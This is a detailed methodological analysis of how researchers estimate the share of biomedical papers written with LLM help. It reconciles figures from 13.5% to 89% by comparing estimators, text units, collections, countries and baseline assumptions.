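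Saad and Ting's test is a serious reason for caution about using the formula on long texts, but it does not show that the biomedical estimate is wrong by a similar amount. Nearly every astronomy paper must contain at least one word as ordinary as "observed", so the divisor in this test was probably very small and the result unstable. The 0.025 cut-off is there to remove such word sets, and Saad and Ting give no standard error for their 51%. Holzwarth and colleagues also ran their method on random passages of 255 words, which cannot get longer from year to year, and still estimated LLM use in 67% of abstracts and 68% of discussion passages for December 2025. Growing length cannot explain those figures, although it may have raised the 89% estimate for whole papers.

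### The effect on the estimate for 2024 abstracts

With the new estimator, the figure for 2024 abstracts rises from at least 13.5% to 31% (standard error 2 points). Both figures are based on the original list of 379 words, but the studies analyzed different sets of papers. Holzwarth and colleagues used PMC and kept only papers that had an introduction, methods, results and discussion. The baselines also differ, so the estimator may not account for the whole increase.

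Lee avoids that complication by applying both kinds of calculation to the same collection of Korean abstracts. For 2025, the frequency gap gave a lower bound of 20.6%, and the 2026 estimator gave 41.9%. For the first eight months of 2026, they gave 33.0% and 72.1%. The new estimator roughly doubled the result in both periods. The two biomedical figures for 2024 abstracts, 13.5% and 31%, differ by a factor of 2.3, so a change of estimator can produce most of that difference even if the two samples had the same true prevalence.

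## What the 89% counts: whole papers, open-access research articles, December 2025

Holzwarth and colleagues used the same formula and the same collection of papers for their 31% and 89% estimates. The 31% is for abstracts from 2024 and the 89% is for full papers from December 2025, so the 58-point difference comes from searching more text and from the later date. The choice of papers could also affect the estimates, because the collection is not a random sample of biomedical research and differs from the one used for the 13.5% estimate.

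### Whole papers, sections and short passages

A text counts if an LLM helped even slightly with any part of it, so a longer text is more likely to count. The median abstract in the collection has 248 words and the median paper has 5,156, about 21 times as many. If an author writes the abstract unaided but has ChatGPT smooth two paragraphs of the discussion, the full paper counts but the abstract doesn't. Full papers should therefore give a higher estimate than abstracts, even when the authors and their habits are the same.

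Length also affects the word counts themselves, so Holzwarth and colleagues repeated the analysis on one randomly placed 255-word passage from each section, or on the whole section if it was shorter. The median abstract in the data they explored first was 255 words long.

| Part of the paper | Median length in words | Estimate for the whole part, December 2025 | Estimate for a passage of up to 255 words, December 2025 |
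|---|---|---|---|
| Abstract | 248 | 68% | 67% |
| Methods | 1,270 | 54% | 32% |
| Results | 1,852 | 58% | 46% |
| Discussion | 1,179 | 78% | 68% |

Passages from introductions came to 59%, according to Monnerat.

Estimated LLM use is ten points higher in whole discussions than in abstracts, but nearly the same when both are cut to 255 words. The cut hardly changes the figure for abstracts because more than half of them are already shorter than that. Authors seem to use LLMs on a paragraph of discussion about as often as on an abstract, and a discussion has more paragraphs.

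The estimate for methods sections is 24 points lower than for discussions, even though methods sections are slightly longer. Comparing passages of equal length widens the difference to 36 points (32% against 68%). Authors may have less use for an LLM in methods sections, which consist largely of doses, instruments and standard procedures. But using passages of equal length doesn't control for how readily an LLM leaves marker words in each kind of prose. An LLM correcting the grammar of a sentence about centrifuge speeds has few occasions to add "crucial" or "notably", so the 32% for methods may be a larger underestimate than the 68% for discussions.

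The two columns also suggest how much of a section authors put through an LLM. If 54% of methods sections and 32% of random methods passages had some assistance, a passage from an assisted methods section had about a 59% chance of being assisted. The same division gives 79% for results and 87% for discussions. Authors who used an LLM on their discussion apparently tended to use it on most of the section, while those who used one on their methods more often treated only a part. However, missed marker words in the short passages would produce the same pattern, and the estimates cannot separate the two explanations.

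LLM use in different parts also tends to occur in the same papers. If authors had decided about each part independently, at the rates for whole parts in the table, almost 99% of papers would have had at least one assisted part. The estimate for full papers is 89%, compared with 78% for discussions alone, so about half of the papers with no sign of assistance in the discussion had none anywhere.

The 89% is a share of papers, and the share of text with LLM assistance is much lower. Weighting the five passage estimates by the median lengths of the sections gives a rough figure of 50%, so about half of the 255-word passages in a typical paper from December 2025 would have had some LLM assistance. A passage counts even if the LLM changed only one sentence in it. The passage estimates are not exact, but no plausible correction to them would raise the 50% to 89%.

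王 reports that Kobak finds the 58% figure for results sections worrying because LLMs can invent data. That concern about LLMs is fair, but a word count cannot show whether an LLM affected the numbers in a results section or only the sentences around them.

Saad and Ting found no similar advantage for full texts in astronomy. Their model, which counts marker words in proportion to length, gave 54% for the full texts of 2025 papers and 75% for the abstracts of the same papers, with wide and overlapping error ranges. They argue that document length explains why earlier estimates from abstracts and full texts disagree. In biomedicine, length can explain only part of the disagreement. Their model pools the sections of a paper, so unassisted sections dilute the marker words from an assisted one. This makes it hard to detect papers with slight, local LLM use, which are the papers Holzwarth and colleagues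 set out to count.

Growing paper length may still have inflated the 89%. But if the 68% estimate for discussion passages is right, at least 68% of the December papers were LLM-assisted, because a paper with an assisted passage in its discussion is an assisted paper. The passages cannot show how much of the remaining 21 points reflects actual LLM use.

### Which papers the collection contains

Holzwarth and colleagues downloaded PMC files dated 23 January 2026, which held 7,125,722 papers. They kept only dated, English-language papers with an introduction, methods, results and discussion. The abstract and each of these four sections had to have at least 250 characters. This left 1,602,404 papers (22%), of which 1,194,287 are from 2017 or later.

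Journals name their sections differently, so the team treated "Findings" as results and "Data" as methods, for example. They took an untitled first section to be the introduction, which kept in papers from journals that print no heading there. But reviews, editorials and letters rarely have all four sections, so few can have been included. Research papers that combine "Results and Discussion" under one heading were probably excluded too.

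For their 13.5% estimate, Kobak and colleagues accepted any complete English abstract in PubMed of 250 to 4,000 characters, whether it came from a review or a research article, in a subscription or an open-access journal. PubMed adds about 1.5 million papers a year. The 2026 collection averages about 133,000 a year, about one-eleventh as many.

About a sixth of the papers in the collection come from three multidisciplinary journals: *Scientific Reports* (8.1%), *Nature Communications* (4.7%) and *PLoS ONE* (3.9%). Another 1.8%, or about 21,000, are preprints, which are in PMC because the funder required it. If a journal in PMC later publishes one of these preprints, both versions stay in the archive and the same study can count twice, but there are too few preprints for this to affect the result much.

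The restriction to open access probably raises the estimate relative to PubMed as a whole. In 2024 abstracts, Kobak and colleagues found frequency gaps of 21 points for MDPI journals and 20 for Frontiers journals, both from open-access publishers, compared with 10 for a group of specialized Nature journals and 7 for *Nature*, *Science* and *Cell* combined. An open-access collection should contain a larger share of papers from journals like those of MDPI and Frontiers than PubMed does, and a smaller share from selective subscription journals. Kobak and colleagues point out that part of these differences may come from publication speed, since journals that publish quickly print more recently written manuscripts and so show a rise in LLM use sooner.

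The requirement for four standard sections may have the opposite effect. The gap for computational fields was about 20 points in 2024, and it reached about 50 in a cluster of papers on recognizing objects in images, most of them in the MDPI journal *Sensors*. These papers often have headings such as "Related work" and "Proposed method", so the requirement would have excluded many of them from the 2026 collection. Excluding reviews could matter too, since reviews are all prose and an LLM can help with all of it.

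The collection probably gives a higher figure than PubMed would, but nobody has measured the difference. The gap for MDPI was about 1.6 times the gap for all of PubMed. In the extreme case that LLM use across the 2026 collection matched MDPI's, and assuming the new estimator preserved that ratio, the 31% for PMC abstracts would correspond to about 20% for PubMed. The real difference must be smaller, since the three largest journals in the collection belong to neither MDPI nor Frontiers. But both publishers spread their papers over many journals, so together they could still account for a large part of the collection.

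### Differences between countries

The country estimates show how much the mix of authors could matter. Holzwarth and colleagues assigned each paper to the country of the first author's first affiliation. These estimates cover all of 2025 and use the shorter list of 251 marker words, so the comparable figure for the whole collection is the 68% from the same list, not the 77% or the 89%.

| Country of first author | Papers, 2017–2025 | Containing a marker word, 2022 | Containing a marker word, 2025 | Estimated LLM use, 2025 (standard error in points) |
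|---|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea | 25,537 | 72% | 96% | 85% (2) |
| China | 246,000 | 75% | 97% | 82% (2) |
| Iran | 9,399 | 68% | 94% | 78% (3) |
| Japan | 59,863 | 68% | 86% | 55% (4) |
| Germany | 54,827 | 90% | 96% | 53% (4) |
| USA | 208,178 | 93% | 97% | 39% (5) |
| UK | 64,347 | 91% | 95% | 28% (7) |
| All countries with a majority of native English speakers | 333,161 | 92% | 96% | 37% (3) |
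| All other countries | 719,959 | 79% | 95% | 72% (2) |

Chinese and American papers contained a marker word equally often in 2025. Their estimates differ because their baselines, the shares of papers that would have contained one without LLMs, were different. In China, 3% of the 2025 papers had no marker word, and the 82% estimate implies that about 17% would have had none without LLMs. In the UK, the corresponding shares are 5% and about 7%. These are so close that a small error in the baseline changes the UK estimate a lot, which is why its standard error is much larger than China's. The order of the countries with the lowest estimates is also very uncertain, since Australia (31%) and France (33%) each have an error of 11 points.

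Such errors are too small to explain the gap between the highest and lowest estimates, and the starting point doesn't explain all of it. Japan and Iran both started from 68% in 2022, but the share rose to 94% in Iran and only to 86% in Japan. Their estimates are 23 points apart, although neither country is natively English-speaking. Something other than the baseline must explain the difference, whether it is how much authors use LLMs or how carefully they remove the traces.

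Kobak told 王 that the higher figures outside the English-speaking countries were unsurprising because researchers there use LLMs to translate and polish their text. In the 2024 abstracts, the frequency gap was already about four times as large for South Korea as for the UK. The new estimates for the two countries differ by a factor of three.

The mix of countries has a fairly small effect on the total. About 32% of the papers with a known country come from the English-speaking group. (Holzwarth and colleagues write that the country is known for 80.2% of the collection, but the two groups in their table add up to 88%.) The estimates for the two groups are 35 points apart, so moving 1% of the papers from one group to the other would change the total by about a third of a point. If half of all biomedical papers came from the English-speaking countries instead of a third, the 2025 total would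 be about six points lower. That would be worth correcting, but it is a small part of the gap between 13.5% and 89%.

### Growth from 2023 to December 2025

The estimated share of full papers written with LLM help rose from 19% in 2023 to 52% in 2024 and 77% in 2025. For December 2025 alone, it was 89%.

A yearly figure includes papers from early in the year, when fewer authors used LLMs than in December. If use rises steadily, the yearly figure roughly matches use at the end of June, five and a half months before mid-December. Between 2024 and 2025 the yearly estimate rose by 25 points, or about two points a month. Another five and a half months at that rate would take it from 77% to between 88% and 89%. The December estimate therefore fits the yearly figures without a sudden jump at the end of the year. The rise cannot continue at that pace, because use would reach 100% by about May 2026.

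The team dated each paper by its publication date, using the first day of the month or season if the archive gave no exact day. Peer review and production often take months, so authors had drafted many of the December papers in the first half of 2025 or earlier, though some may have used an LLM only when they revised. When LLM use is growing rapidly, a series based on publication dates therefore lags behind authors' current use. Saad and Ting avoid most of this delay in astronomy by dating each paper to the day its authors first posted it, so their 2025 data and the biomedical 2025 data cover slightly different periods of writing.

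Delays in papers reaching PMC could bias the estimate for the last month upwards. Holzwarth and colleagues used files from 23 January 2026, so their collection includes a paper dated December 2025 only if PMC received it within a few weeks. This favours publishers that deposit articles immediately. If those publishers also have authors who use LLMs more, the 89% is somewhat too high for December as a whole. A later copy of the archive would settle this. Nearly all papers from earlier years have had time to arrive, which is another reason to prefer the 77% when comparing the study with others.

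### The arithmetic of the gap

The route from 13.5% to 89% has three steps for which Holzwarth and colleagues supply the figures.

| Estimate | Value | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| PubMed abstracts, 2024, frequency gap | 13.5% | |
| PMC abstracts, 2024, 2026 estimator | 31% | +17.5 |
| PMC full papers, 2024, 2026 estimator | 52% | +21 |
| PMC full papers, December 2025, 2026 estimator | 89% | +37 |

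The changes add up to 75.5 percentage points, and the later date accounts for 37 of them, or about half. The average rose 25 points from 2024 to 2025, and using the December 2025 figure instead of the 2025 average adds the other 12.

The size of each step in a breakdown like this can depend on the order of the steps. The last two can be checked in reverse order because the team also estimated LLM use in abstracts from December 2025, at 68%. Changing the date first raises the estimate for abstracts from 31% to 68%, or 37 points. Moving from abstracts to whole papers then raises it from 68% to 89%, or 21 points. Both steps are the same size as before.

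The exact match between the two 21-point gaps is partly luck. The estimate for full papers in 2024 has a standard error of about four points and the one for abstracts about two, so either gap could easily be a few points larger or smaller. The same gap also represents a larger share of the papers with unassisted abstracts in December 2025 than in 2024. Of every 100 papers in 2024, 69 had no LLM assistance in the abstract, and searching the rest of the paper found it in 21 of those (about 30%). In December 2025, 32 had none in the abstract, and searching the rest found it in 21 of those (about two thirds).

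The rise from 13.5% to 31% reflects both a new estimator and a new collection. In 王's report, Kobak attributes the rise to the method, which he describes as more sensitive to LLM use, and he is probably right about most of it. In Lee's Korean abstracts, where the collection stayed the same, the new estimator gave 2.0 to 2.2 times the old frequency gap. Multiplying 13.5% by those factors gives 27% to 30%, which would leave one to four percentage points for the collection and everything else. But Korean abstracts are a weak guide to English ones, because the factor depends on how common the marker words were initially. Applying the new estimator to all PubMed abstracts from 2024, or calculating the old frequency gap for the PMC abstracts, would separate the two causes.

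Even then, changing the estimator would not always add 17.5 points. For full papers from 2025, the same change raises the result by 56 points with the list of 251 words, although that list is poorly suited to the old method. The estimator would therefore probably account for a larger share of the gap if it were changed last, after the text and the date.

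## Why estimates from word distributions came out lower

The 13.5% figure is a lower bound, so a higher estimate does not contradict it. Liang and colleagues and Siler, however, tried to estimate the actual amount of LLM influence by comparing how often words occur in different bodies of text, and they still got lower figures. Liang and colleagues found only 22.5% in computer science, their highest field, mostly because they counted sentences rather than papers. Siler counted papers and put 2025 at 57%, while Holzwarth and colleagues put it at 77%. Siler's method misses many LLM-influenced papers whose word use still looks human.

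### How the mixture model works

Liang and colleagues needed two sets of sample texts, one written by people and one by an LLM. The human set came from 2020 papers. For the LLM set, they had an LLM condense a paragraph from a human paper into an outline, then write a full paragraph from that outline. The new paragraph covers nearly the same content as the original, so differences in wording should come from the writer and not the topic. They did not ask ChatGPT to write a paper from just a title because it would have invented the results.

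For each word *t*, they then calculated the share of human sentences that contain it, *h*_t, and the share of LLM sentences that contain it, *m*_t. If words occur independently of each other, the probability of a human sentence with exactly the words of sentence *x* is

*H*(*x*) = (product of *h*_t over all words in *x*) × (product of 1 − *h*_t over all words not in *x*)

The probability for an LLM sentence, *M*(*x*), has the same form with *m*_t. If a share α of the sentences in a collection comes from an LLM, the probability of *x* is (1 − α) *H*(*x*) + α *M*(*x*). The estimate of α is the value between 0 and 1 that makes all the observed sentences together most likely, which means it maximizes

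Σ log[(1 − α) *H*(*x*_i) + α *M*(*x*_i)]

A single word is enough to estimate α, the share of LLM sentences. If "pivotal" appears in 1 of every 1,000 human sentences, 11 of every 1,000 LLM sentences, and 3 of every 1,000 sentences in new papers, α is (3 − 1) / (11 − 1), or 20%. The full model combines such evidence from the whole vocabulary, including words that LLMs use less than people do.

Holzwarth and colleagues set the unknown *p*_LLM to 1 in the 2026 formula, whereas Liang and colleagues measured its equivalent in their LLM samples. A measured frequency below 1 makes the divisor smaller and the estimate larger. For the same texts and words, the mixture approach should therefore give a higher estimate than the 2026 formula, so the lower figures must have another cause.

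To test the model, Liang and colleagues mixed known amounts of LLM text into sentences from papers dated January to November 2022. They tried shares from 0% to 25% in steps of five points, with 30,000 sentences at each share, and the error was always below 3.5 percentage points. This is good evidence that two years of ordinary change in scientific vocabulary don't make the model inaccurate. It is little evidence of accuracy at higher shares, and Liang and colleagues acknowledge that the model tends to overestimate low shares and underestimate high ones. The test also appears to have used LLM text of the kind the model had learned from, so it doesn't show how accurate the model is on sentences that an author wrote and an LLM only polished.

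The collection held 1,121,912 papers from January 2020 to September 2024: 861,253 from the preprint server arXiv, 205,094 from the biology preprint server bioRxiv, and 55,565 from 15 journals in the Nature portfolio. Liang and colleagues sampled up to 2,000 papers a month from each field or source.

| Field or source | Abstracts, November 2022 | Abstracts, September 2024 | Introductions, September 2024 |
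|---|---|---|---|
| Computer science (arXiv) | 2.4% | 22.5% | 19.6% |
| Electrical engineering and systems science (arXiv) | 2.9% | 18.0% | 18.4% |
| Nature portfolio | 3.4% | 8.9% | 9.4% |
| Mathematics (arXiv) | 2.5% | 7.7% | 4.1% |

ChatGPT came out on the last day of November 2022, so the column for that month measures false signal. Subtracting it leaves a rise of 20 points in computer science but only 5.5 points in Nature portfolio abstracts. The Nature portfolio is the closest of these four to biomedicine, but it is a poor substitute because the 15 journals are selective and include some for physics, chemistry and materials. The rise on bioRxiv was between those for electrical engineering and the Nature portfolio.

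### A share of sentences is not a share of papers

The α of 22.5% is a share of sentences, although Liang and colleagues don't define α quite consistently. In their method section, they first call it the fraction of "AI-modified documents", but then explain that a data point can be a document or a sentence and that they used sentences for the main results. In the caption of their main chart, they also define α as the fraction of sentences that an LLM had substantially modified.

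Readers have often mistaken the estimated share of sentences for a share of papers. *New Study* (2025), a news report reposted on an academic blog, states that "up to 22% of computer science papers" show signs of LLM input. Kobak and colleagues likewise describe Liang and colleagues' earlier results, 7% for the Nature portfolio and 17% for computer science, as the fractions of papers that were LLM-assisted. Holzwarth and colleagues list the sentence figures in the same column as other teams' estimates for papers, without noting that the unit differs.

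The difference can be large. Take 1,000 papers of 100 sentences each. If 600 of the papers are LLM-assisted and an LLM altered 30 sentences in each of those, it altered 18,000 sentences out of 100,000. The prevalence is 60%, but α is 18%. For papers of similar length,

α = β × *s*

where *s* is the average share of altered sentences in an LLM-assisted paper. The same 18% could come from 18% of papers that an LLM rewrote from start to finish, or from 90% of papers with a fifth of their sentences altered. Since *s* can't be above 1, β can't be below α. An accurate α is thus another lower bound on the share of LLM-assisted papers, and how far below the true share it lies depends on how thoroughly authors use the tool.

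Holzwarth and colleagues analyzed both whole papers and one random 255-word passage from the main text of each paper, so their study alone can show how the unit of analysis affects the estimate.

| Unit | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | December 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole paper | 19% | 52% | 77% | 89% |
| Random 255-word passage | 7% | 21% | 36% | 40% |

Both rows use the same papers and formula, but the estimate for 2024 drops from 52% to 21%. Missed marker words may explain some of the drop. A passage is still about ten times as long as a sentence, so counting sentences should lower the figure further. The 40% for December 2025 is lower than the rough 50% from weighting the separate section estimates, probably because methods passages seldom contain marker words and so have extra influence on the formula when all sections are pooled.

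Liang and colleagues also checked that light corrections, which they did not want to count, would barely raise α. When an LLM proofread 1,000 abstracts from each of five arXiv fields, α rose by only about one percentage point. Under Holzwarth and colleagues' definition, all of these abstracts were LLM-assisted. The 2026 estimator would also miss many of them, but even a light edit of a 5,000-word paper has many chances to add a marker word.

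### Counting sentences in the same archive

Computer science preprints differ greatly from biomedical papers, so the most useful comparison is with a study that applied the mixture model to PMC. In *AI-Assisted Writing Is Growing Fastest Among Non-English-Speaking and Less Established Scientists*, Liu, He and colleagues (2025) analyzed 2,000,582 papers from PMC's open-access subset that journals had accepted between 2021 and 2024. They included reviews and required only an introduction and a discussion totaling at least 30 sentences, so they had nearly four times as many papers per year as Holzwarth and colleagues.

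Liu and colleagues estimated that LLMs generated 20% of the sentences in papers from non-English-speaking countries by the end of 2024, up from 4% before ChatGPT. For English-speaking countries, the share rose from 6% to 17%. They analyzed only introductions and discussions because they expected less LLM text in methods and results, so the share for whole papers would be lower.

The 17% to 20% is consistent with Holzwarth and colleagues' estimate that 52% of papers in 2024 were LLM-assisted if an LLM had altered between a third and two fifths of the sentences in those papers' introductions and discussions. But the 52% is an average for the year. About 65%, halfway between that and the 77% for 2025, is a better match for the end of 2024, and then 26% to 31% of sentences would be enough. Subtracting the model's estimates of 4% and 6% for the period before ChatGPT lowers the required share to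 between 17% and 25%.

All of these values are plausible if authors mostly use LLMs to polish their English. The passage estimates suggested that authors who used an LLM on a discussion tended to use it on most of the section, but if both teams are right, only a minority of the sentences resembled ChatGPT's own prose.

This removes the contradiction but doesn't confirm the 52% figure. Any prevalence of about 20% or more would fit the sentence figures with some value of *s*, which nobody has measured in published papers. Someone could therefore accept the result from Liu and colleagues in full and still think that 52% is too high.

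The 17% and 20% are also approximate. Liu and colleagues used word probabilities that Liang and colleagues had calculated for bioRxiv, instead of producing their own LLM samples. Liang and colleagues had no bioRxiv introductions because they couldn't download the full texts in bulk, so the probabilities presumably describe abstracts, but Liu and colleagues applied them to introductions and discussions. They also estimated α separately for each paper. Because an estimate can't fall below zero, random errors push the average for purely human papers above zero, which may account for part of the 4% and 6%. The growth rates that Liu and colleagues highlight, about 400% and 183%, depend heavily on those starting values and mean little if they are mostly error.

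The two teams disagree more about countries. Holzwarth and colleagues estimated 37% and 72% for their two language groups in 2025, a much wider gap than the 17% and 20% that Liu and colleagues found. This is partly because Liu and colleagues counted a country as English-speaking if at least 20% of its people speak English. Their list includes India, Pakistan and even South Korea, which has the highest of the 2026 estimates. Their results differ more clearly between individual countries. Between 2021–2022 and 2023–2024, the average share of LLM sentences rose from 4% to 14% in China, but only from 5% to 8% in the Netherlands.

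### How the LLM sample changes the answer

A mixture model's estimate depends on how the researchers made their sample of LLM text. Estimates can therefore differ considerably, as they did in two studies of computer science abstracts on arXiv. Geng and Trotta (2024), in *Is ChatGPT Transforming Academics' Writing Style?*, estimated an LLM share of about 35%, while Liang and colleagues estimated 18% for February 2024.

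Geng and Trotta made their sample by giving real abstracts to the November 2023 release of GPT-3.5, the model behind the first public version of ChatGPT, with the prompt "Revise the following sentences:". They then compared how often each word occurred before and after the revision. In computer science, "significant" rose from 0.09 to 0.18 uses per abstract, while "is" fell by 14% and "are" by 17%. Liang and colleagues also used ChatGPT, but with their two-step outline prompts.

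For a single word, the estimate from Geng and Trotta is the change in published abstracts divided by the change that the LLM caused in the sample. For many words at once, they use a least-squares fit:

η = Σ *d*_i *x*_i / Σ *x*_i²

Here *d*_i is the change in word *i*'s frequency in published abstracts from its average in the years before ChatGPT, and *x*_i is the change expected if an LLM had revised every abstract. The paper calls the result η "LLM impact" rather than a proportion of papers, because different uses of an LLM change word frequencies by different amounts.

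The estimate depends as much on the size of *x*_i as on how much authors used LLMs. Suppose "significant" rises from 0.09 to 0.12 uses per published abstract, an increase of 0.03. The increase in the sample of GPT-3.5 revisions was 0.09, which gives an estimate of 33%. If a heavier prompt had produced text with 0.27 uses per abstract, the increase in the sample would be 0.18 and the estimate would fall to 17%, although the published abstracts are the same. An LLM produces nearly every word when it writes a paragraph from an outline but keeps much of the author's wording when it revises one. The sample that Liang and colleagues used should therefore have the stronger LLM style, which lowers the estimate.

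Holzwarth and colleagues cite the 35% and the 18% as evidence that such results depend strongly on prompts and models. The results do depend on them, but these two estimates also differ in other ways. Geng and Trotta counted uses per abstract, while Liang and colleagues recorded whether a sentence contained a word. The two papers also used different words and different years for the human baseline. Their dates are further apart than "early 2024" suggests, because Geng and Trotta's last period ran from about mid-October 2023 to the first days of January 2024. LLM use was rising, so their estimate for February would probably have been above 35%, which makes the disagreement larger.

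Geng and Trotta's check of their own method provides cleaner evidence. They mixed real abstracts with abstracts that GPT-3.5 had revised, in known proportions up to 50%. They then repeated the test, changing only the prompt used to revise the mixed-in abstracts, to "Please rewrite the following paragraph from an academic paper:". Most estimates were too high, with errors that were small at low proportions and grew as the proportion rose. So a mild change in the prompt's wording can change the result. Lee's Korean study showed a much bigger effect when the sample changed from drafted abstracts to merely polished ones.

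Kobak and colleagues raised this objection before the 2026 study, noting that no set of LLM samples is guaranteed to represent all the ways authors use LLMs. Geng and Trotta accept this, and present the 35% as relative to their one simple prompt. They note that the value could exceed 100% if people use more precise prompts in practice, and say they are more interested in the density of LLM style than in how many people use the tools.

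The same uncertainty applies to biomedicine. Liu and colleagues reused samples in which ChatGPT had written whole paragraphs. If real authors' LLM-edited sentences typically had half as strong an LLM style as those samples, the 17% to 20% would correspond to about 34% to 40% of sentences. This calculation is an illustration, not a correction, but it shows that the choice of samples could change a mixture estimate by as much as two years of growth in LLM use would. The 2026 estimator avoids this problem because it needs no such samples, but it depends on the assumption about *p*_LLM.

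### Siler's comparison of word rates

Siler's figures of 12%, 36% and 57% for 2023 to 2025 are shares of articles, so the distinction between sentences and papers does not apply to them. Siler chose the 228 words for the score because their frequency had risen sharply after 2022. Holzwarth and colleagues say the method calculates how often these words appear per 1,000 words in each article, then compares the distribution of these rates before and after 2022. They argue that it underestimates LLM use because the rates of human-written and LLM-assisted papers overlap.

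An invented example shows why overlap matters. Suppose papers fall into three groups by their rate of marker words, and 77% of all the papers are LLM-assisted.

| Rate of marker words | Human papers | LLM-assisted papers | All papers | Excess over human papers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 80% | 10% | 26% | None |
| Medium | 15% | 20% | 19% | 4 points |
| High | 5% | 70% | 55% | 50 points |

Someone who knows only the human column and the column for all papers would find an excess of 54 points in the medium and high groups. The true prevalence is 77%. The comparison misses the assisted papers that have low rates, and also as many assisted papers with medium or high rates as one would expect to find among human papers anyway. The overlap is the sum of the smaller value in each row of the human and assisted columns, here 10 + 15 + 5, or 30%. In general,

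excess = β × (1 − overlap)

The excess equals the prevalence only if the overlap is zero, meaning that every assisted paper uses marker words at a higher rate than any human paper. The overlap can't be zero, because some scientists often used "crucial" and "notably" long before ChatGPT, and having an LLM tidy two paragraphs of a 20-page paper hardly changes the paper's overall rate. Siler's finding that LLM influence ranges from subtle traces to articles written mostly or entirely by an LLM also implies some overlap.

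The argument therefore holds for the direction of the error. An overlap of 30% would also roughly match its size, turning the 19%, 52% and 77% from Holzwarth and colleagues into 13%, 36% and 54%, compared with the 12%, 36% and 57% Siler reported. One constant fits surprisingly well across three years in which prevalence quadrupled, but this is limited evidence for the overlap, because anything that lowered Siler's figures by about 30% every year would fit equally well, including a real difference between the two collections. The 2023 estimate from Holzwarth and colleagues also has a standard error of five points, so almost any moderate overlap would fit that year.

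Siler's 57% isn't a strict lower bound either. If authors had started using the 228 words more often after 2022 without LLMs, the comparison would count that increase as LLM influence. A comparison that doesn't project earlier trends forward would also overstate the excess, as in the civil engineering study. This error would offset the effect of the overlap, but it's hard to tell by how much.

Siler's articles come from Elsevier, Frontiers, MDPI and PLoS and cover many fields, so the true prevalence among them may differ from that in PMC. The mix of fields probably doesn't help explain why Siler's estimate is lower. In *Have LLM-associated terms increased in article full texts in all fields?*, Thelwall and Kousha (2026) found lower apparent LLM use in life science journals than in journals for social sciences, electronic engineering and environmental science. Including those other fields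 should, if anything, make the prevalence higher than in a biomedical collection. However, the finding for life science may not hold for medicine, and a rise in certain words may reflect a field's writing style as well as its use of LLMs.

The mix of publishers, by contrast, could make Siler's figure lower than one for PMC, even if both teams had used the same method. Siler found more LLM-associated language at young for-profit publishers than at their competitors. Elsevier, an old publisher with many subscription journals, is by far the largest of the four, and its articles probably dominate the total. PMC's open-access part has a larger share of journals like those of MDPI and Frontiers.

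The two collections would need very different authors to produce the whole 20-point gap for 2025. Going by the country estimates from Holzwarth and colleagues, nearly nine in ten of Siler's articles would have to come from mainly English-speaking countries, compared with about a third in PMC. The overlap is more likely to be the main cause, with the mix of publishers adding or subtracting a few points. Researchers could check this by running both methods on the biomedical articles from Frontiers and PLoS, because these are open access and many of them should be in both collections. Any remaining difference would come from the methods alone.

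## Errors that could make the 2026 estimate too high or too low

The accuracy of the 89% estimate depends on its human baseline, which Holzwarth and colleagues call their central assumption. The estimate is too high if people would have used more marker words without LLMs than the baseline predicts, and too low if they would have used fewer. LLM-assisted papers without marker words also lower the estimate, even if the baseline is right.

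### How much depends on the baseline

The UK estimate of 28% for 2025 implies a baseline of about 93%. With the 91% baseline observed in 2022, the same word counts would give 44%, so a two-point change in the baseline changes the estimate by 16 points. For the whole collection, raising the baseline from about 84% to 90% would lower the estimate from 68% to 50%. These figures are imprecise because they are calculated from rounded percentages. The UK's 44%, for example, could be anything from 35% to 53%.

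The December estimate is less sensitive to errors in the projection, because the number of papers without a marker word had fallen to 11% of the number projected for human writing. The table shows how three of the estimates would change if the projection were wrong.

| Human papers without a marker word, compared with the projection | 2024 | 2025 | December 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A quarter more | 62% | 82% | 91% |
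| As projected | 52% | 77% | 89% |
| A quarter fewer | 36% | 69% | 85% |
| Half as many | 4% | 54% | 78% |

An error large enough to eliminate almost all of the estimated LLM use in 2024 would still leave an estimate of 78% for December 2025. A large error is more likely for December 2025 than for 2024, because human writing had more time to depart from its old trend. But the December estimate would fall to 50% only if people writing without LLMs produced less than a quarter of the expected number of papers without a marker.

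A modest change in writing style could halve that number. Suppose 10% of human papers are projected to contain no marker words, and that these words occur at random. If people used marker words 30% more often than the trend predicted, the share without one would fall to 5%. A 12% increase in use would cut the share by a quarter. The 51% that Saad and Ting got from neutral words in astronomy corresponds to an error about as large as the one in the last row.

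### LLM words in human speech and writing

People may be learning these words from LLMs. Unscripted speech can help test this because a chatbot can't have edited it. Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Empirical evidence of Large Language Model's influence on human spoken communication*, found that words ChatGPT favours, such as "delve", "boast" and "meticulous", were entering spontaneous speech. According to Lee, they analysed hundreds of thousands of hours of podcasts and academic talks, and the use of "delve" and similar words rose abruptly after ChatGPT's release. The words have no obvious connection with AI as a topic, and words that are about as common normally spread slowly. In an experiment, the team also saw early signs that people pick up such words while chatting with an LLM, but it tested participants only once, after a brief distraction.

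*Model Misalignment and Language Change* (2025) examined 22.1 million words of unscripted conversation from science and technology podcasts and found a "moderate yet significant" rise in LLM-associated words after 2022. Synonyms that LLMs do not favour showed no consistent rise or fall, so a general change in what the speakers talked about is a less likely explanation. The study does not determine whether exposure to AI or natural language change caused the rise.

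If scientists' unaided writing changed as much as podcast speech, a moderate rise would be enough to affect the estimate. *Exploring the Structure of AI-Induced Language Change in Scientific English* (2025) also found signs of ordinary change in PubMed abstracts, where "important" and other declining words followed a pattern consistent with organic language change, unlike the words that spiked. A straight line fitted to 2018 to 2022 cannot account for a change that began later.

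The UK figures give a rough upper limit for the effect. If no British author used an LLM in 2025 and changes in human writing caused the whole excess of marker words, those changes would have cut the number of British papers without a marker by 28%. The same cut in every country would lower the estimate for the whole collection from 68% to 56%. Lowering it to 50%, as a baseline of 90% does, would require a cut of 36%. Some British authors did use LLMs, so the real effect of changing habits there was probably below 28%. It could be larger in other countries, since authors who learn scientific English partly from ChatGPT's corrections have more opportunity to adopt its vocabulary.

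Holzwarth and colleagues acknowledge that people may copy the style of LLMs, consciously or not, and that the straight line becomes less reliable with each year after ChatGPT's release. They believe such effects are "smaller and slower" than those of direct editing. This is plausible, but their only evidence is that their estimates broadly agree with surveys. As they point out, frequency gaps, mixture models and Siler's method all have the same weakness, but the 2026 formula magnifies it. With the 251-word list, a one-point error in the baseline changes the frequency gap by one point and the new estimate by about two.

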